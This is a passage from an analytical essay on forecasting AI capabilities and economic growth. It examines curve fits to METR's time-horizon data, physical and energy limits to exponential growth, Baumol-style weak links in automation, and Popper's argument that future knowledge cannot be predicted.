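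Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why errors grow in this way. In their version of Moore's law, each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost, falls by an average percentage, and then receives a random shock. A shock is permanent, because the next year starts from wherever it left the cost. If the forecaster estimates the average from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

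τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope, which throws the forecast off by more each year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past record, and beyond that point most of the squared error comes from the slope. With m = 5, the typical error after 20 years is about nine times the error after one year.

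Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts reached, much as the formula predicts. They were larger than the simplest version predicts, because a good year tends to follow another good year, but a version that allows for this matched them well. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest range. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and fitted trends had predicted.

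This is good evidence that extrapolation can work, but the sample may make it look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not reliably become cheaper, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They dropped these after seeing the whole record, whereas a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving.

AI also lies outside the range of their data. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the sample, and METR's time horizon has grown faster still, even at the slowest rate METR has estimated. The technologies that improved fastest had the most erratic trends. American milk became about 2% cheaper each year with hardly any variation, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year on average, but at a rate that varied enormously.

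### Three doubling times for one record

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a different doubling time for each of three starting dates. The table extends each trend from the 320-minute time horizon of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 70 hours |
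| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from less than two weeks of full-time work to about nine months. The shortest record gives the fastest trend, and its slope is the hardest to estimate. A forecaster who prefers that trend has to believe that something changed around 2024 and that the change will last.

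The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or 10-fold growth in a year, compared with 17-fold on the new one. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated the length of the others.

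In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much such uncertainty about human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR's testers were more skilled on harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

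In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and some of that rapid growth may have come from crossing the range where difficulty hardly changes. This can't explain all of the recent speed, because the rise from 60 minutes to 320, which is above that range, took only nine months, a doubling about every 113 days.

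### A logistic curve with its inflection point in the past

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same record might already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but put the inflection point far in the future.

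The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because they fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, the longest horizons count most. Predicting 10 minutes for a model that manages 5 adds 25 to the total squared error, while predicting 176 for one that manages 160 adds 256, although the first prediction is wrong by a factor of two and the second by 10%. Only the logistic curve was fitted to keep this kind of error small. It also has an extra adjustable number, and neither curve was tested on models left out of the fitting.

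Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the tasks they used, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes that July. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

METR had measured Opus 4.5 on that same collection at 289 minutes, well above the ceiling, although the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes the ceiling. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 719 minutes on the new collection. The change of tasks can't account for the difference. Among the recent models that METR measured on both collections, the largest increase was 55%, for GPT-5. Dividing the Opus 4.6 figure by 1.55 still leaves about 460 minutes, more than twice the ceiling, so the simple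 logistic curve was wrong about where growth would stop.

The researchers' other model has held up better so far. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for language models' basic abilities and one for their ability to reason through a problem at length. The first curve's inflection point is in November 2024 and the second's is in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the results for Opus 4.6 can't count against it.

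Ge and colleagues also prove that several logistic curves multiplied together can look exponential for a long time if their inflection points come one after another. Each technology takes over as the previous one levels off, and growth ends when no new one arrives. In the simplified version they analyse, however, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each curve's own percentage growth rate falls over time. METR's trend sped up, and the fitted model can match that only because it adds reasoning as another technology in late 2024. The model therefore doesn't show whether another will follow.

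A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The evidence supports the February paper's weaker claim. In that paper, the researchers called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

### A hyperbola that reached infinity in November 2026

A few months earlier, a similar comparison had produced the opposite forecast. After METR measured GPT-5, Valentin2026, in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, fitted the horizons with

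H = A/(t₁ − t)^q,

where t₁ is the date at which the horizon H becomes infinite, and A and q are constants. The date depended heavily on q. It was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2, 15 November 2026 for q = 3 and December 2027 for q = 5. Valentin2026 thought that q should not exceed 3 and noticed that the date for q = 3 almost coincided with von Foerster's date for an infinite human population. He also stressed that an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would not by itself be a technological singularity.

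The hyperbola seemed to fit much better than an exponential because Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the horizons. Another user, gjm, showed this in *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential*. With q = 2, the hyperbola's total error was 0.21 and the exponential's was 1.29. When gjm fitted the exponential to the horizons as well, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. Valentin2026 checked the code, agreed and put a correction at the top of his post.

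Ge and colleagues warned about the same mismatch in their own results. An exponential fitted to logarithms will usually look worse than any flexible curve fitted to minutes, whether that curve approaches a ceiling or infinity.

Opus 4.5, released after gjm's correction, provides a small test. Extending gjm's exponential to late November 2025 gives about 234 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes on the old tasks, while the hyperbola with q = 1 had already gone to infinity. The exponential was reasonably close, but this is one model with a very wide interval. gjm recommended an exponential only for short-term forecasts, because a double exponential fitted about as well and implied much faster growth, while an S-shaped curve fitted slightly better and implied much slower growth.

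### Curves that agree about the past

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, makes the comparison fairer by fitting every curve the same way. Its model estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system together, then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The four shapes fit METR's data about equally well, but they imply very different dates for the first AI system with a horizon of a month or of 125 years of human work.

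| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average dates, and the uncertainty around each is large. For the 125-year horizon, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight-line fit and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic fit.

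The reanalysis also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity. The method requires choosing a range of plausible dates for the singularity before using the data, which normally narrow or shift that range. Here the range hardly changed, and the same would have been true whether it started around 2030 or 2060. The data contained almost no information about when a singularity would come, or whether one would.

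A stricter test is to fit the curves to earlier AI models and check how well they predict later ones. Epoch AI did this with eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola. For METR's data, it took logarithms, fitted the curves to models up to January 2024, and measured how well they predicted models from the next six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process until it reached the end of the data.

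On the three measures that showed acceleration, two straight lines did best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. For METR's horizon, that means exponential growth with a shift to a faster rate in 2024. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate. The test also covers only short forecasts, and a curve that predicts the next six months well may not be reliable for 2032.

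### When growth has to end

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that exponential growth must level off but argues that this doesn't tell anyone when. He is answering people who dismiss alarming AI forecasts because every exponential turns into an S-curve. His main example is the logistic curve by Ge and colleagues, which the next AI model overshot. He also notes that birth rates kept falling while United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected them to flatten out, and that the growth of solar power continued while energy forecasters expected it, year after year, to stall.

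The examples show that people have called the end of a trend too early, but Alexander picked them to make that point, so they can't show how often it happens. His own chart of air-speed records levels off at about 3,500 km/h, after several generations of engines had each replaced the last. Von Foerster's population formula failed because he and his colleagues extended a trend that was about to end.

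Alexander therefore proposes a default for people who know nothing about the cause of a trend. Lindy's law, as he uses it, puts the median remaining life of a trend at the time it has already lasted. If a trend has run for T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s/(T + s).

He dates the present era of AI from 2019, so in 2026 T was seven. The median remaining time is then seven years, and the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

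Alexander's rule depends on how long ago the trend last changed shape. Epoch found such a change in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, about 1.7 years before May 2026. With T = 1.7, the median time to the next change falls to 1.7 years, and the chance of a change within two years rises to 54%. That 54% includes the chance of another acceleration like the one in 2024, so it doesn't make a slowdown more likely than not.

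Even if the trend continued for seven years, the forecast would depend heavily on its slope. Starting from Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 196 days would lead to tasks that take one person about 22 working years, compared with more than a million working years for a doubling time of 89 days.

Lindy's law can also fail badly when people know something about the trend. By 1960, human population had roughly followed a hyperbola for two thousand years, so the rule would have implied only about a 1% chance that it would leave that curve within twenty years. The growth rate fell below the hyperbola's in the 1970s. Alexander recommends the rule only when people know nothing about the trend, and he asks anyone who predicts a slowdown to explain what will cause it.

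*METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, is the best reply to him and does this. It attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. While this training uses a small part of a company's computing power, the company can expand it much faster than its total computing budget. Going from 1% of the budget to 50% is a 50-fold increase, but after that the share can only double. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year towards the earlier threefold, which would be a slower exponential rather than a ceiling. Because the prediction includes a cause and a date, we could learn something if it proves wrong.

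### Evidence from November 2026

By autumn 2026, METR's original tasks had become too easy to measure the best models reliably. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models on 20 November and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

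That counts against a general levelling-off by mid-2026, but the progress was uneven. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curve fitted to tasks a computer can check may be a poor guide to work whose success takes months to judge.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this gap is growing. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle there with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This evidence is important because most people want to forecast real work. But employees choose which tasks to hand over, and if they give better models harder problems, the success rate can stay flat while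 the models improve. The record is also very short, covering only four months at one company.

The results of METR's stay at Anthropic suggest that progress is accelerating. Progress since October 2025 was estimated to be roughly twice as fast as in the 19 months before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to TheZvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, after which progress returned to its old rate. He thinks a lasting change in the rate looks more likely when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

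A jump and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart soon after they happen, because both put the newest models above the old trend line. If the horizon doubles every four months and a new model has twice the expected horizon, it is four months ahead of the trend. Later models will stay four months ahead if this was a single jump, but their lead will keep growing if the slope has become steeper.

### Mechanism, ceiling and break

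A good fit over a long record supports a forecast over a shorter period, with error margins that widen over time. It doesn't identify what causes the growth. Suppose that the total number of units ever made doubles every two years and the cost per unit falls by 10% a year. Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates it to total production, both fit perfectly, with Wright's showing a 19% fall for every doubling of production. But if the factories closed, Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling by 10% a year, while Wright's would predict that they stay the same.

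Nagy and colleagues found that the two laws forecast about equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction. The data contain few sharp falls in production, which would make the two laws' forecasts differ. AI presents the same problem, because companies have kept increasing their spending on computing throughout the period METR's record covers. A curve plotted only against time can't show what would happen if that spending stopped growing.

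We also can't tell where a curve's ceiling is from the curve alone until growth has come close to it. People who know a ceiling in advance generally have another source of information. Epidemiologists can count how many people can still catch a disease, and Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. No one has a comparable calculation for the abilities of AI systems.

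Statistics can partly account for breaks in a trend. Several of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied had sudden changes of slope, and the error margins already include their effect. Those margins are a reasonable guide if the next break in AI resembles the past breaks in solar panels and transistors. But none of the 53 technologies could carry out the research that improved it, so their past forecast errors can't be used to estimate how large a break would be if AI systems took over the work of improving AI.

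## What continued exponential growth would and would not bring

If the economy keeps growing at a constant 2% a year, output rises by 81% in every thirty-year generation. Output that starts at 100 gains 81 in the first generation, 147 in the second and 266 in the third. Each generation sees larger absolute gains than the one before, but the same proportional change.

### From 2% to 30%

Forecasters often use growth of 30% a year as the mark of "explosive growth". The table compares it with growth of 2%.

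| | 2% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 35 years | 2.6 years |
| Growth in 10 years | 1.2-fold | 14-fold |
| Growth in 30 years | 1.8-fold | 2,600-fold |
| Growth in 100 years | 7.2-fold | 250-billion-fold |

An economy growing 30% a year grows about as much in one year as an economy growing 2% a year does in 13. The difference matters because many things in human life take a fixed time. During a child's twelve years at school, an economy that grows 2% a year becomes 27% larger, while one that grows 30% a year becomes 23 times as large. A law or a power station that takes a decade to complete would take effect or open in a different economy from the one its planners knew. Many people would call that a rupture in history, but the rupture would occur when growth rose from 2% to 30%, and growth could then stay constant at the new rate.

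### Atoms, sunlight and waste heat

No positive growth rate can last forever in a finite world. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that 2% growth for 8,200 years would multiply the world economy by

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. The economy would reach the same point in about 620 years if it grew 30% a year, and in about 20 years if output doubled every month.

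The estimated number of atoms hardly affects these dates. If the galaxy had a million times as many, 2% growth could last only about 700 years longer.

The speed of light limits how much growth expansion into space can support. Sandberg points out that the volume of space people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, that volume grows by about 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century, 2% after 150 years and 0.3% after a thousand. If resources are spread evenly through space, an economy that needs them in proportion to its size can't keep growing at 2% a year indefinitely.

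Energy sets an earlier limit. World energy use grew roughly 2.3% a year over the past century, or tenfold every hundred years. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy calculates that if this continued, after just over 400 years people would be using energy faster than sunlight brings it to Earth. They would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,300 years, and that of every star in the galaxy 1,100 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so people could not reach all those stars in time. Capturing the 30% of sunlight that Earth reflects would delay the first of these limits by only 16 years, according to Murphy's blog, Do the Math.

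Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth warms until it radiates as much heat as it receives. In Murphy's simplified model, the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) is about

255 × (1 + w)^(1/4) + 33,

where w is waste heat divided by the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the 33 degrees come from greenhouse gases. Today w is about one ten-thousandth. The table shows what happens if it keeps growing tenfold every century.

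| Year | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.1% | Less than 0.1 °C |
| 2200 | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 2300 | 10% | 6 °C |
| 2400 | 104% | 50 °C |

If energy use kept growing exponentially, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in the 2430s. This limit applies to any energy source that adds to Earth's natural supply, including nuclear fusion, though people could avoid it by moving industry into space. Energy growth has already been slowing for fifty years, and Murphy expects it to stop long before waste heat becomes a serious problem, so he doesn't offer the calculation as a forecast.

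These limits mean that growth in energy and materials must end, but not that it will end soon. Karnofsky writes in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that some readers of his essay replied that the limit wouldn't matter for a few thousand years. They have a point, since a limit 8,200 years away is compatible with steady growth for the rest of this century and many more.

Much faster growth would reach physical limits much sooner. If the economy and its energy use both grew 30% a year, then in about 35 years people would be using energy as fast as sunlight delivers it to Earth. But the economy would by then be about 10,000 times its present size, so it could expand greatly before reaching that limit.

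### Whether value needs matter and energy

An economy can grow without using more of anything physical. Economic output is the quantity of goods and services multiplied by their prices, and people pay for counselling, art and software that use few materials. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, accuse Murphy of a category error for applying physical arguments to output, which is not a physical quantity. They give the example of a new pill that prevents pain or dementia, which may use no more energy than an old pill but be worth far more. Sandberg makes a similar point about knowledge and culture. Physics limits how much information an object can hold, but the limit for a one-kilogram object a metre across is around 10⁴³ bits.

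Economic growth has already separated to some extent from the use of energy and materials, a process called decoupling. Murphy finds that world energy use has grown by about 2% a year while the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year, which together give economic growth of about 3%. He doubts that the improvement can continue for long. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Some of the apparent savings in rich countries also come from moving industry abroad.

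Murphy's main answer, which doesn't depend on efficiency, is that physical goods can't become a negligible share of the economy. If physical activity stopped growing when it made up half the economy, and total output kept growing tenfold every century, physical goods would make up 5% of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. People would then spend a tiny share of their income on food, energy and materials, even though they couldn't live without them and the supply couldn't expand. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. If the physical share couldn't fall below 25%, total output could at most double after physical growth stopped.

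Murphy's story of one buyer acquiring the whole supply is not very convincing, because food's share of spending has fallen greatly in rich countries without anyone doing that. But farmers were producing more food as that share fell, whereas the supply in Murphy's example is fixed. Richer people would bid against one another for it, so its price would rise. His conclusion follows if other things are poor substitutes for physical goods.

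Abbot and Malani's pill is itself a physical good, which suggests a way around the problem. If people keep finding more valuable ways to arrange the same atoms, physical goods can keep their share of spending while total output grows. Nobody has shown where such improvements must stop.

Karnofsky accepts that economic value could keep growing for a very long time without using more material, but doubts that it could grow 2% a year for ten thousand years. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,000 years, and 1,200 years later it would have to be another 20 billion times as valuable. Karnofsky says this doesn't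 prove that such growth is impossible. It does show how much more value would have to come from the same material. Growth at this rate has lasted only a couple of centuries so far.

Growth projections for the next few centuries depend heavily on ordinary assumptions about productivity. Between 1965 and 2020, output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year. If that continued and neither population nor energy use grew, income per person could also rise by 1.2% a year. Abbot and Malani use a model in which output keeps growing at its historical rate and energy makes up for any shortfall in productivity. They vary β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

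| β | Time until waste heat becomes a limit |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Less than 100 years |
| 1.1 | Less than 200 years |
| 1.045 | About 300 years |
| 1 | More than 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | Never |

The dates vary so much partly because energy's share of output in the model is only 2%. If productivity falls 1% short, people must use about 65% more energy to compensate. In reality, they would probably accept slower growth long before they overheated the planet. The short dates are therefore better evidence that growth may slow than that waste heat will soon stop it.

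### When one input grows much faster than the others

Inputs that improve slowly can hold an economy back long before it reaches a physical limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, because hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make it three times as effective. World output grows by about 3% a year.

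In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how this can happen. A factory worker produces far more in an hour than one did a century ago, but performing a string quartet still takes four musicians the same amount of time. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

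Uneven productivity growth can slow the growth of the whole economy. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide services, and people always want the two in the same proportion. If productivity rises by 4% a year in goods and not at all in services, total output at first grows by 2% a year. But as making goods requires fewer workers, more of them move into services. After fifty years, only about 12% of workers still make goods, and total output grows by about 0.5% a year, even though productivity in goods still rises by 4% a year.

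Computers may show the same effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became far more plentiful, but its price fell so much that businesses now spend a smaller share of their income on it.

### Unlimited computing and twice the output

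A small example shows how far one input can raise output by itself. Suppose that an economy uses computing, C, and human work, H, which are equally important, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. Output is then

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/H).

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. The table shows what happens when computing grows and human work stays the same.

| Computing | Output | Computing's share of spending |
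|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Unlimited computing reduces 1/C to zero but does not change 1/H, so output only doubles. After that, output can grow only as fast as human work improves.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who are economists at Stanford, call such scarce inputs "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If one part of the economy becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

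(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is that part's original share of the economy and σ is the elasticity, which must be below one. The table gives the resulting rise in output.

| Infinitely productive part | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, one third | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half the economy | 35% | 100% | 700% |

These gains are one-off, but a gain of 19% spread over ten years would add almost 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling a rate of 2%.

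The elasticity matters more than the share. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, mainly because studies of capital and labour usually find values below one, but the American estimates that Nordhaus relied on were close to one. At exactly one, infinite productivity in any part of the economy would make total output infinite. The result therefore depends on an elasticity that economists have measured only in economies where machines did a limited range of work.

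### How quickly the weak links disappear

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, machines take over one task after another. The tasks not yet automated may hold back growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas.

Jones and Tonetti account for machines that improve over time, and estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated after that year, so most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. They estimated how many tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a method they call a "heroic measurement".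 If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum advantage in machines' rate of improvement across the whole business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. If automation continues at its historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. If the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

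Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the vast majority of weak links must disappear before economic growth accelerates. He adds that weak links could bring the dangers of AI sooner than the benefits, because someone could do great harm by using AI to damage one essential link, such as the financial system. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones expects AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly. His argument is about how much that improvement adds to the rest of the economy.

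### If machines replace the scarce input

In the two-input example, output no more than doubled because computing couldn't do human work. If machines learn to do it, both inputs can grow together. When each grows by 30% a year, so does output, whatever the elasticity between them.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation means output depends on machines alone, and machines can make more machines. Suppose a fifth of output goes into new machines and 5% of the existing ones wear out each year. If the stock of machines is worth two and a half years of output, as it is at the start of their model, it grows by 3% a year. If better machines can produce the same output with a stock worth only half a year of output, the stock grows by 35% a year. Further improvement would raise the rate again.

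The more a weak link limits output, the greater the reward for replacing it. When computing reaches 100 in the example, 99% of spending goes to human work. Doubling computing again would raise output by about half a percent, but doubling the supply of human work with machines that can do it would nearly double output. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect that the remaining human tasks will become bottlenecks and that pressure to automate them will rise.

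In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. But Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines can do everything, so they and Bayesian Investor disagree mainly about when, if ever, that will happen.

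Some tasks may stay scarce. Jones and Tonetti's examples are rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A good enough robot could do the wiring and play football, but many spectators would still pay to watch people. If such services are essential and nothing can replace them, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at providing them. If people are willing to buy other things instead, a shortage of these services won't hold back the rest of the economy.

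Even if machines replaced human work, some inputs would still be scarce. Machines need land, energy and materials, and experiments take time, so one of these could become the next limit on growth. Growth would not necessarily stay near 2%, though, because the economy could become many times larger before reaching that limit.

We can't infer from past growth how many tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. In one, machines eventually do every task; in another, people keep 3% of tasks permanently; in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the historical pace of automation, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

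## Why a growth curve does not say what will be invented

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that by 1975 a single chip would hold about 65,000 components. In the same article he expected chips to lead to home computers and portable communications equipment. Moore got the component count by extending a line through a few data points, but he could not have derived the uses of chips from that line. He also did not predict what discoveries would be made in between, such as how to build a memory chip that can be erased and rewritten but keeps its data when the power is off.

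The leading chips of 1975 came close to the figure Moore had forecast, and home computers, which he also forecast, went on sale in the same decade. Philosophers who argue that nobody can predict future knowledge mostly mean its content. It is less clear that their arguments apply to forecasts of totals or of what a technology will do.

### Popper's five steps

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked social theories that claim to find laws of history and use them to predict its next stage. Marxism was his best-known target. He called such theories "historicism", and in the preface he claimed to have refuted them on purely logical grounds. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history* quotes his outline, which has five steps:

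1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Popper's reason for this step is that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had worked out how the internet would operate, their discovery would have been part of what was known in 1957.

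Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim that we can't predict future knowledge is true only because of how he defines future knowledge. It compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam answers because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This truism doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't show that the future contains discoveries nobody has foreseen.

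The objection is correct but only slightly weakens Popper's argument here. The article accepts, based on past surprises, that unforeseen knowledge will probably influence history. Popper's second step then becomes a well-supported empirical claim rather than a logical truth. People who forecast a singularity can hardly reject that claim, since they expect new knowledge to arrive faster than ever.

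The third step is weaker. Popper himself wrote that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. But new knowledge also makes solar panels cheaper, and people can forecast their cost without knowing what the improvements will be. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Farmer and Lafond's tests of such cost forecasts suggest that discoveries nobody could have described in advance still have a fairly regular combined effect on costs. Sandberg (2021) also argues in *Popper vs macrohistory* that Popper's critique goes too far.

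### Why a predictor can't predict itself

Popper accepted that his short argument for the second step was not a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he argued at greater length that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation on Friday, and someone asks it on Monday for Friday's result. If there is no shortcut, it has to do the calculation. If it finishes by Wednesday, it has the result then, and from that point the result is no longer future knowledge. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors that exchange information, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

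This limits what a society can know about itself, but one part of it may learn things before the rest. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may see. The agency kept it secret, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially the same method in 1977. For four years, a few people at GCHQ could have described in detail an important discovery that the outside world hadn't made yet. This doesn't refute Popper, because GCHQ was part of the society in question, but it means a particular forecaster may know more about next year's discoveries than Popper's argument seems to allow. Staff at an AI company who have seen an unreleased model are in a similar position.

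### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point in 1981 with a conversation set in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, a hub and spokes, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it himself. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction already introduces the concept.

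The word "radically" excludes inventions such as the flying machines that Jules Verne and other writers described before anyone had built a practical aeroplane. MacIntyre replied that a flying machine only combines two familiar ideas, a bird and a machine. His argument also concerns only predictions with rational grounds, not lucky descriptions.

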